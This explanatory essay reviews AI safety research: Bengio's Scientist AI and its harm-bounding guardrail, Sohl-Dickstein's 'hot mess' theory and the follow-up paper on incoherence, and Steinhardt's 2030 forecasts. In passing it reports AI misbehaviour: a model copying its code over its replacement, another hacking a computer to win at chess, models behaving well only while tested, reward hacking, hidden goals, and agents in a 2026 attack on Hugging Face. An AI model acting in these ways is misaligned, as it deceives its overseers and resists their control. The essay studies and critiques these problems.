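Bengio would train the system to approximate Bayesian inference. In principle, this means giving every possible theory a starting weight, higher for simpler theories, and multiplying it by how well the theory accounts for the data. The new weights, rescaled to add up to one, are called the posterior. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers using these weights. Nobody can list every theory, so a large neural network would have to learn to imitate the calculation.

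Answering questions can be unsafe because an answer can serve as an instruction. In the original post, which *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* quotes at length, Bengio counted answering questions among the safe uses. In the current version, he divides the design into two networks. The AI Scientist only generates theories, and the AI Agent answers questions. He calls the second network an agent because someone can ask it how to achieve a goal. If the question also includes sensor readings, a simple program like Auto-GPT is enough to turn the answers into actions in the world.

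This is a large concession, because anyone who has the safe network, the AI Scientist, can train the second one with it alone. Bengio admits that some people would build unsafe systems for profit or military advantage, or because they want AI to replace humanity. His design can prevent a system from acquiring goals by accident, but only laws can stop people from adding them. He therefore also suggests banning powerful autonomous AI unless its developers can prove it safe.

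*Annotated reply* similarly objects that Bengio would give better science to many people with poor ethics. It proposes delegating ethical reasoning to AI as well, which would leave little reason not to make the AI an agent. That would require solving the problem Bengio is trying to avoid. One commenter gave a better answer, that accidents and misuse are separate problems and a design that solves the problem of accidents is worth having.

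### Rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

By February 2024 Bengio was also asking how an AI that takes actions could do so safely. He thinks ordinary training is dangerous because it tends to settle on one explanation when several fit the data. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. Both explanations fit the records, but prescribing more of the drug is safe only if the second is true.

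Bengio's rule is to reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. He argues that the correct theory must be among the plausible ones, so the rule rejects any action that the correct theory predicts will cause such harm. He calls this a "perfectly safe way to act", provided that the AI can keep track of all the plausible theories.

In practice a neural network will misjudge some theories. Treating a false theory as plausible only makes the system too cautious, but overlooking a true one is a serious danger. Developers can't find the overlooked theory by asking the network for more, because it almost never proposes theories it considers unlikely. Bengio would train it to explore more widely and have it read every theory people have written down. Then the AI would foresee any harm that a person using a plausible published theory would have foreseen. This helps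 least with dangers nobody has thought of, which a superhuman AI might be unusually good at creating.

He has a partial answer to that. The same network would both choose actions and check them, so a theory missing from the check would also be missing from the planning. The AI couldn't plan a harm that depended on a theory it didn't have, though it could still cause one by accident. But this protection disappears if the system checks an agent that another company built, because that agent may have theories the checker lacks.

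### The harm bound

In August 2024 Bengio and six co-authors expressed the rule mathematically. In the accompanying post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explained that tests before release are not enough, because they cover only some situations and an AI may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A guardrail would instead check every proposed action just before the AI takes it.

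Their more general theorem gives this bound on the probability of harm:

P(Hₜ = 1 | Z₁:ₜ, τ\*, xₜ) ≤ max over i in I(α) of P(Hₜ = 1 | Z₁:ₜ, τᵢ, xₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z₁:ₜ | The first t observations |
| xₜ | The context, including the proposed action |
| Hₜ | 1 if harm occurs, 0 if it doesn't |
| τᵢ | Candidate theory number i |
| τ\* | The true theory, which has number i\* |
| P(i\*) | The weight of the true theory before any observations |
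| α | The cut-off for counting a theory as plausible |
| I(α) | The set of plausible theories |
| δ | The accepted chance that the guarantee fails |

The left side is the real probability of harm, and the right side is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ × P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds at every time and in every context.

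The central step of the proof is that evidence rarely misleads a Bayesian very badly. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it is greater than α. Any group of theories has a combined weight of at most one, so the true theory passes the cut-off and the maximum includes it.

The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

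- the candidate theories can be numbered, and the true one is among them with a starting weight above zero;
- the system calculates the posterior exactly;
- every theory gives a probability for the harm that people actually care about;
- whoever sets α knows a lower limit for the starting weight of the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

The observations don't have to be independent. If they are, and no two theories make identical predictions, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and uses that theory's estimate of the probability of harm. After enough observations, the estimate is at least as high as the real probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed.

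The formal version makes a weaker claim than the February post, where the correct theory was plausible by definition. In the paper, the theory stays plausible with a stated probability, and only if the system considered it.

### Three theories about a bacterium

Suppose an AI proposes releasing a modified bacterium to clean up an oil spill, and a guardrail rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of major harm. It has three theories about what will happen.

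| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bacterium dies when the oil is gone | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B: it survives in small numbers | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C: it spreads and destroys fisheries | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The average prediction is the sum of the last column, 3.32%, so a guardrail using it would allow the release. But if C is true, the real risk is 60%, about 18 times the average. With α at 0.03, C counts as plausible because its weight of 5% is more than 3% of the total, so the pessimistic guardrail uses C's 60% and rejects the release. The simpler rule also selects C because it has the largest product.

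A theory can block a release only while it has enough weight. If further tests cut C's weight to 0.1%, its prediction no longer counts. The highest remaining prediction is then B's 1%, so the guardrail allows the release.

The average is still a reasonable estimate of the risk, and one could use it more cautiously by lowering the limit. In this example, a limit of 0.25% on the average would reject every action that the pessimistic rule rejects at 5%, because even C's small weight would push the average over 0.25%. The pessimistic rule has the advantage that its estimate covers whichever plausible theory turns out to be true, which matters when the first mistake can't be undone.

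Higher stakes require a smaller α. If the three theories started with equal weights, an α of 0.03 would be small enough for a 90% guarantee, which is far too weak for preventing a catastrophe. Limiting the chance of failure to one in a million would require an α below about one in three million. Realistic theories would require a far smaller α. In the February post, Bengio suggests halving a theory's starting weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A theory that takes 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a short sentence, would start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. Evidence can shrink the weights of false theories very quickly, but only if those theories make different predictions from the true one about things the system has already observed.

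The simulation in the paper shows the same tension. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions and learned from the payoffs, but a payoff above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. There were only 1,024 possible theories, so the computer could calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio and his co-authors ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each guardrail. With a very small α, the pessimistic guardrail rejected almost everything, and with α close to one it allowed frequent explosions. At values in between, it did about as well as the average, and sometimes earned less while causing more explosions. These results are consistent with the theorem but give little reason to prefer the pessimistic rule in practice.

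Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. If every action carried exactly that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be 93%. Anyone setting the limit for a real AI would have to consider everything the AI might do over its lifetime.

The definition of harm causes another problem. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when someone records harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the records ever become inaccurate, the second theory will fit the data better, even though it is the wrong one. The paper partly solves this by setting α low enough to keep both theories. A system that counts tampering with the records as harm can then avoid the first instance of tampering.

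The conference referees could check all this, and a journal, *Superintelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment*, had already published Bengio's paper in March 2025. But correct theorems don't show that anyone can meet their conditions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, calls the paper careful and honest about its assumptions, but asks whether people can enforce them without assuming what the guarantee should establish. The contributor who shared Bengio's August post on LessWrong described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. That seems right, since Bengio's own list of open problems includes calculating the posterior with a reasonable amount of computation and stopping an agent from finding loopholes in the guardrail.

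### From a paper to an organisation

In February 2025 Bengio and his co-authors presented the Scientist AI as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies were building. By then it was again meant to answer questions as well as generate theories, as in the original May 2023 post.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio announced a nonprofit to build the Scientist AI. He cited experiments in which one model copied its code over the model due to replace it and another hacked the computer when it was losing at chess. He compared the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. Its first job would be to check the actions of other companies' agents. That use lacks the protection that comes from having one network do both the planning and the checking.

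The human writing that AI systems learn from contains many lies and mistakes. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed rewriting the training data so that verified facts and people's claims take different forms. "The Earth is flat" becomes "someone said that the Earth is flat", which is true. The system then has to explain why the person said it, and the best explanation may be that the person held a false belief. Users could then ask what is true and get an answer to that question instead of what a person would probably say.

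### The 2026 safety argument

The 2024 theorem assumed a perfect calculation of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues ask what could go wrong when developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate that posterior. They worry most that training might give the Predictor a hidden goal, which would lead it to understate the danger of actions that served the goal.

Their main safeguard, which they call consequence-invariance, is that developers may reward the Predictor during training for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after it answers. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as nobody uses those effects to select or adjust the Predictor. Separate code handles any actions and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

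The central result is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. The paper groups the Predictors that random initialisation could produce according to their scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

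The paper gives no such numbers, and the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to understate harm consistently across many questions, which a network is very unlikely to do by chance. Rarity alone would prove little, since networks that write good English are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them easily. That is why the paper compares Predictors with similar scores, and why C matters so much. Training finds networks that write good English because it rewards good English. Under the restriction, it would never directly reward a harmful plan, but it could still favour one indirectly if dangerous networks happened to share some feature that training does reward.

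The formal definition of consequence-invariance doesn't exclude every goal either. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the system's published prediction influences the direction. The definition requires the system to treat positive and negative numbers as mirror images. The system can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would then have to steer equally hard towards −5. But it can steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

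They answer several objections. One is that accurate prediction is itself a goal, so the Predictor might try to make the world easier to predict. They reply that it would gain nothing by doing so, because the training data are already fixed. Developers can add later observations to the data for a new Predictor, but they must not choose between versions based on what happened after release. Companies would find this rule hard to follow, since they routinely keep the version that customers like best.

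Another objection is that some predictions make themselves true. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but a reassuring forecast might have come true as well. In the paper's proposal, the separate code chooses between such predictions using criteria that people can inspect. That is better than a hidden preference, but somebody still has to decide which outcome to prefer.

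The hardest objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to make an AI report what it actually believes. Bengio and colleagues would have the Predictor support its answers with explicit statements and check that their probabilities are consistent. They acknowledge that the Predictor might still hold beliefs it can't put into words, but argue that such a system would have to give many coordinated wrong estimates to cause a catastrophe, which returns the argument to C and R.

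The new formalisation also changed what "safe" means. The 2024 bound concerned harm under the true theory, whereas the 2026 paper measures danger by the posterior. If nothing in the data indicates a hazard, the Predictor can be honest and pass the test yet still allow the harm. The guardrail again relies on an average over theories, with a margin for error, instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory. The paper states requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished method for doing so.

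LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but calls its result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The formal case excludes misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor. The publicity for an April 2026 interview with Bengio was less careful. A careers charity's forum post, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), introduced him as believing he had found out how to make AI "incapable of deception".

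In the interview, Bengio says he now wants to turn the Predictor into an agent because the world is demanding agents. The Predictor would estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and the agent would take the best one. In 2023, the possibility of using the Predictor this way was a weakness of the design. He believes modified training can give the agent similar guarantees, but the July paper doesn't prove this.

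LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It will also retrain existing open models, which is much cheaper but loses the theorem's guarantees. A full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions, and LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, so for now retraining is the only way it can afford to test a large model.

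## Sohl-Dickstein's essay on whether smarter systems act less coherently

Bengio wants to build AI without goals because he fears what a superhuman AI might do in pursuit of one. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that a very intelligent system would stick to a single goal. In his March 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he disputes the scenario in which a machine far cleverer than any person pursues nothing but one wrong goal. He agrees that AI could change the world in terrible ways, and he lists several catastrophes that seem to him at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence, including a world war in which every side uses AI against civilians, and a state that tells an obedient AI to make everyone compliant forever.

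### Why a smarter system might be a bigger mess

An AI can be misaligned because it single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal or because its actions don't serve any consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein calls behaviour coherent if it fits one consistent set of goals, and "supercoherent" if it fits one much better than the behaviour of any human or human institution does. An AI would have to be supercoherent to cover the Earth in paperclip factories, and he thinks most people who fear such an AI assume that supercoherence comes with intelligence. He proposes the opposite: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be."

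Sohl-Dickstein starts with people, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet constantly change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He thought the language models of early 2023 were similar. When one did something unexpected, its behavior was ill-conceived and almost never served some other clear goal. A slightly different prompt or random seed would have produced something else.

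His more general argument is that more complex systems have more ways to work against themselves. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, but a large company does thousands of things at once, and its sales staff may promise a product that its engineers have decided not to build. To pursue only one goal, a system must rule out almost everything else it could do, and a more capable system has more to rule out. Training doesn't automatically rule out these other behaviours. Developers train a language model to predict text, and people then use it for work that has little to do with prediction. In reinforcement learning, the target often shifts during training because the system learns partly from records of its own outdated behaviour.

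This is a good reason not to take coherence for granted, but it doesn't show that coherence falls as intelligence rises. A complex system can also have more ways to correct itself, such as the auditors a company employs.

Sohl-Dickstein also thinks that failures resembling industrial accidents would surprise people less. A supercoherent AI might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, whereas an incoherent one would make visible mistakes throughout its development.

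### Fourteen volunteers and sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to test the hypothesis by experiment, but there is no agreed measure of intelligence or coherence that covers ants, companies and chatbots, so he measured the opinions of 14 people he knew. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning.

Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which came to 60 entities altogether. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, with instructions to consider what an entity was capable of and not how well it used that capability. One of the five had also drawn up the list of organisms. Another six sorted the same 60 by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein put that question to them in three ways:

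- how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function (a score for how desirable each outcome is);
- how well its behaviour matched a self-consistent set of goals;
- how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

He didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis, he shuffled the starting order for each of them, and nobody rated both qualities.

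He then averaged each entity's ranks. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. He gives no correlation coefficients in the text, but in his plots the relationship looks strong for creatures and models and more moderate for organisations. The raters also considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. However, comparisons between categories are unreliable. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual person for intelligence because organisations consist of people.

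The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is larger than the error bars, but says the disagreement "should make us suspicious of exactly what we are measuring". He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because it collects the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. People may also find clever behaviour harder to follow. He writes that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand fewer of the things crows do. The trend could also reverse at some level of intelligence, if very clever systems used their intelligence to make themselves more coherent.

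Sohl-Dickstein's most important caveat is that a less coherent system can still be more effective. He suggests that what a system can achieve is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently would score 50. One with a capability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth would score 200, making it less coherent but four times as effective. If AI develops like this, the survey's findings about coherence could be entirely right and still give no reason to worry less. He thinks researchers can and should measure whether AI is developing this way.

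### Amoebas, oak trees and Congress

Many of the objections in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* concern this caveat. Lauro Langosco suggested setting coherence aside and asking how much influence a system has on its environment. People may be a mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which no other animal does. A system that is good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not its goals are coherent.

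Another commenter rewrote the essay from the viewpoint of an amoeba. Humans are much less coherent than amoebas, so by the essay's reasoning amoebas have little to fear from them. Yet people routinely kill amoebas by pouring bleach down the drain, mostly without thinking about it. The United States Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence and still passes laws that people have to follow. The commenter argued that a reassuring conclusion would require showing that incoherence grows fast enough to cancel out the growth in power. The survey can't show that, because it only ranked entities and didn't measure how much more coherent one is than the next.

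I think this is the right objection to the essay's conclusion that people should worry less about existential risk from misalignment. It gives less support to the paperclip story, because the harm from careless use of bleach is a side effect, while an AI that overthrows every government has to carry out a long plan against people who are trying to stop it.

One reader argued that companies are trying to build AI that is both intelligent and coherent. The reader multiplied intelligence by coherence, much as Sohl-Dickstein had, and called the result general competence. In the reader's view, companies train for general competence because an AI too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete in the marketplace.

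Other readers questioned the measurements. One argued that the organisations on the list were presumably ones the volunteer had heard of, and that an organisation that is neither clever nor coherent seldom becomes well known. Among famous organisations, those that lack one quality will therefore tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated in organisations generally. The same reader suspected that raters had confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree, for example, seems coherent only because a simple description covers most of what it does. In a box with a lever that dispenses water, it won't pull the lever when it needs water.

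Sohl-Dickstein later wrote on Twitter that he found losing control of a collection of hot messes worryingly plausible. This is a substantial concession, and commenters on Jakub's notes about the essay share his concern. One of them saw nothing reassuring in an extremely powerful machine with conflicting goals.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein ended the essay with suggestions for a better experiment. For machine learning models, researchers could use model size instead of opinions about intelligence, and replace opinions about coherence with a test of how much a model's performance changes with the random seed or the wording of the task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the research in summer 2025 in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, was by then working. He had published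 the essay on a blog he kept for things that wouldn't make an academic paper. ICLR lists *The Hot Mess of AI* among its posters for 2026, which means it passed peer review.

The method is to give a model the same task many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Together they make up the error:

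Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, as a system pursuing a wrong goal might, to 1, where its mistakes are entirely random.

Suppose two models each answer ten multiple-choice questions many times. Model A always gets the same eight right and picks the same wrong option on each of the other two. On each question, Model B picks the right option in 80% of its attempts and the same wrong option in the rest.

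| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.32 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 80% |

These figures use the Brier score, which records the chosen option as 1 and each of the others as 0. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. A model that is wrong a fifth of the time therefore has an average squared error of 0.40. Model B's average answer gives 0.8 to the right option and 0.2 to the wrong one, so its squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and the remaining 0.32 is variance. Hägele and colleagues mostly report a logarithmic version of the measure, but the Brier version showed the same patterns.

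Incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. If Model B improved until it answered every question correctly 99% of the time, its error would fall to a twentieth of its previous level, but its incoherence would rise to 99%. Its usual answer would be right, so nearly all of the remaining error would count as variance.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions, larger models

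Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. These were current reasoning models in summer 2025, but companies have since released much stronger ones.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in many subjects |
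| SWE-Bench Verified | Solve 500 programming problems, with unit tests to check the result |
| Model-written evaluations | Say how it would respond to, for example, being disconnected |
| Synthetic task | Imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface |

The clearest finding is that incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model did or the number of actions it took, in every model and task the researchers measured. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

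Difficult questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. That largely rules out difficulty, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the incoherence. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two options plausible, while a long argument can support any option. The incoherence would then come from the questions, and any reasoner might show it.

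Long reasoning by itself evidently doesn't always make a model less consistent. A larger reasoning budget, which developers can set to let a model think for longer on everything, improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget lets a model go back and correct its mistakes, but they couldn't inspect how the companies implement it.

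Averaging helped more predictably. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. In the example above, averaging four of Model B's answers would cut its variance from 0.32 to 0.08 and its incoherence from 80% to 50%. This works for a quiz, but an agent can't average over several attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's database.

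The results for model size are less consistent. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest. Larger models had less bias and less variance at every difficulty level, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models mostly showed the same pattern, except that Llama 3 did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

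For the synthetic task, the researchers trained very small models, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. If powerful AI developed the same way, it would have the right goal before it was competent enough to be dangerous. But every training example came from a program heading for the right place, so the models had no chance to learn a wrong goal well.

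### The dispute over the paper

RobertM, a LessWrong contributor, criticized the paper and its blog post in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He argued that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. Under that definition, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would be almost perfectly incoherent, and he asked whether that should reassure him that it won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

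Sohl-Dickstein replied that the broken model does count as coherent, and that people would be much better off with the other model. If that model ever pursued a goal nobody trained it to pursue, different copies would pursue different goals, and none would stick to one for long. This makes a conspiracy of AIs somewhat less worrying, but it does not reduce the risk of a single very destructive mistake.

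One of the co-authors conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised version, *The Hot Mess of AI*, uses "error-incoherence". ICLR's listing still has the old term, so forum readers, not the referees, probably prompted the change. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for the blog post and revised it, saying they had put it together much more hastily than the paper.

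RobertM's other main complaint was that the abstract emphasises incoherence rising with model size, although in most of the experiments it stayed the same or fell. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings show a robust rise. But one of those is the synthetic task, and the other is the opinion survey from his 2023 essay, which the paper reprints (with 15 subjects instead of 14). Results were mixed in the third setting, which used real language models. RobertM has the stronger argument here, though the results do support Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim that making models larger doesn't reliably make their errors more consistent.

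RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about deception. RobertM wrote that the paper basically assumes that an AI won't hide its aims. Sohl-Dickstein said that an AI that did so would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, which the method would record as bias. That is true only if someone measures the AI while it is acting on those aims, and a science quiz gives it no reason to act on them. RobertM pointed out in the comments that the AI would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

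This dispute stems from the disagreement about method in the 2023 essay. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends from toy systems have often held for much larger models. A commenter who defended the paper on several points thought a fair summary would call it "extremely weak evidence" that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. I would rate the evidence about the same. A system that is very good at pursuing a wrong goal ought to fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures suggest slightly that future AI will not behave like that.

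### Which parts of the essay the paper tests

The paper tests a prediction that Sohl-Dickstein made in a 2023 footnote, that variance would outweigh bias when a superintelligent AI went wrong. The evidence favors his prediction for 2025 models on long tasks. The paper leaves the essay's other claims largely untested. It has no new data on animals or institutions, and it doesn't examine whether a model pursues the same goal from one task to the next, which is closer to what most people mean by coherence. The amoeba objection depends on whether growing capability makes up for incoherence, which the paper doesn't measure either.

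Hägele and colleagues also qualify their conclusion in a way that matters for Bengio's argument. Part of a model's bias can come from a gap between what its developers trained it to do and what they wanted. The researchers believe this gap was negligible in their tasks because those have answer keys and unit tests. They worry that when the training objective is badly specified, the gap will account for most of the error as models improve, because the other errors shrink. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what people intended.

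The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks more like that kind of failure than like an industrial accident, since most of the agents that joined it were pursuing the same goal rather than making scattered mistakes. However, they were exchanging messages, so we can't count them as independent attempts at the same task.

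## Steinhardt's forecasts and four catastrophe stories (2023)

Sohl-Dickstein wanted researchers to base their expectations on measured trends. Jacob Steinhardt was already doing this on his blog, Bounded Regret, and in June 2023 he used the method to predict what large AI models would be like in 2030. He made separate predictions about their abilities, speed and quantity, many of which readers can check individually, whereas Bengio gave a single range of years for superhuman AI.

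In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt makes forecasts about a hypothetical 2030 system he calls GPT2030. He argues that most people forecast by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. He prefers to measure how fast something has been improving, extend the trend, and adjust for reasons it might speed up or slow down. His ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which should miss the true value half the time. He thinks they will miss more often than that, because he didn't allow for surprises.

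Steinhardt's forecasting record was good but short. *AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2023) checks the forecasts he registered in July 2022 for the best scores a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier. The actual scores, 69.6% and 86.4%, were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects did worse. In the first round of one tournament, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, because they hadn't foreseen Minerva, a model that raised the record from 7% to 50% in the summer of 2022.

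Two one-year forecasts are weak evidence about the accuracy of seven-year forecasts. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

### How he gets 1.8 million years of work

A company that has trained a large model has enough computers to run many copies of it, because training consists largely of running the model over and over. Steinhardt estimates how much work those copies could do:

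1. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. It needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens.
2. He assumes that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. Someone thinking at that rate without a break would need about 3,400 years to get through 9 × 10¹¹ tokens.
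3. From the trend in training budgets, he expects a 2030 model to take 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a budget between a bigger model and more data, the cost per token rises only with the square root of the budget. The years of work therefore grow by the square root of 33,000, or about 180.
4. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its budget, so a well-proportioned model gains another factor of four. The total is now about 2.5 million years.
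5. Developers may run out of good text to train on, so he reduces the factor of 180 to about 100. His final estimate is 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

The last step is slightly off, since 3,400 × 4 × 100 is about 1.4 million, but the difference is trivial compared with his range. A reader, Tom Davidson, found a more serious mistake in a related figure, and Steinhardt corrected it. The mistake had in effect given the AI free computing power.

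The estimate depends much more on the assumed speed of human thought. According to the study Steinhardt uses, people think in flashes of words at 380 words a minute, but the same thoughts written out as full sentences would come to about 4,200 words a minute. Using the second figure lowers the estimate from 1.8 million years to about 160,000. Steinhardt mentions both figures and chooses 380 because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen.

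He uses the same benchmark for working speed. GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute in April 2023, roughly the human rate. His median forecast for 2030 is five times the human rate, with a range from half to twenty times. A company could make each copy k² times as fast by spreading it over more chips, at k times the cost per word. With k = 5, a system already working at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed.

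At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* calculates that matching this would take about 40 million people working normal hours, more than all the software engineers in the world. But much work can't be divided among many copies. Commenters pointed out that some problems need one long line of thought, and that extra copies don't make an experiment on cells or crops run faster.

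Steinhardt also estimates that a million copies of the model could pool what they learn, giving it 2,500 human years of learning a day. This comparison overstates the model's learning because, as one reader objected, a person studying a subject looks for gaps in their knowledge, whereas a chatbot learns from whatever its users ask.

### The forecasts in October 2026

Mathematics is the clearest success. In 2023 the Metaculus median for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028, and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal performance in 2025. Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. More precisely, he gave a 50% chance that it would beat the median member of one university's mathematics faculty on five theorems picked at random from a combinatorics journal.

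*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test that the research organisation Epoch AI runs. Those problems require an answer but not a proof. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published manuscripts that included many computer-checked proofs, and warned that the unchecked results could contain errors. The forecast has very probably come true early, although OpenAI chose which theorems to publish instead of having its model tested on five random ones.

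The evidence on coding is less clear. Steinhardt expected superhuman ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) measures something related, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tests unreliable beyond that. Completing two-day tasks half the time is impressive but not obviously superhuman.

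Other measures of coding have problems too. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Coding activity can also grow much faster than software output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

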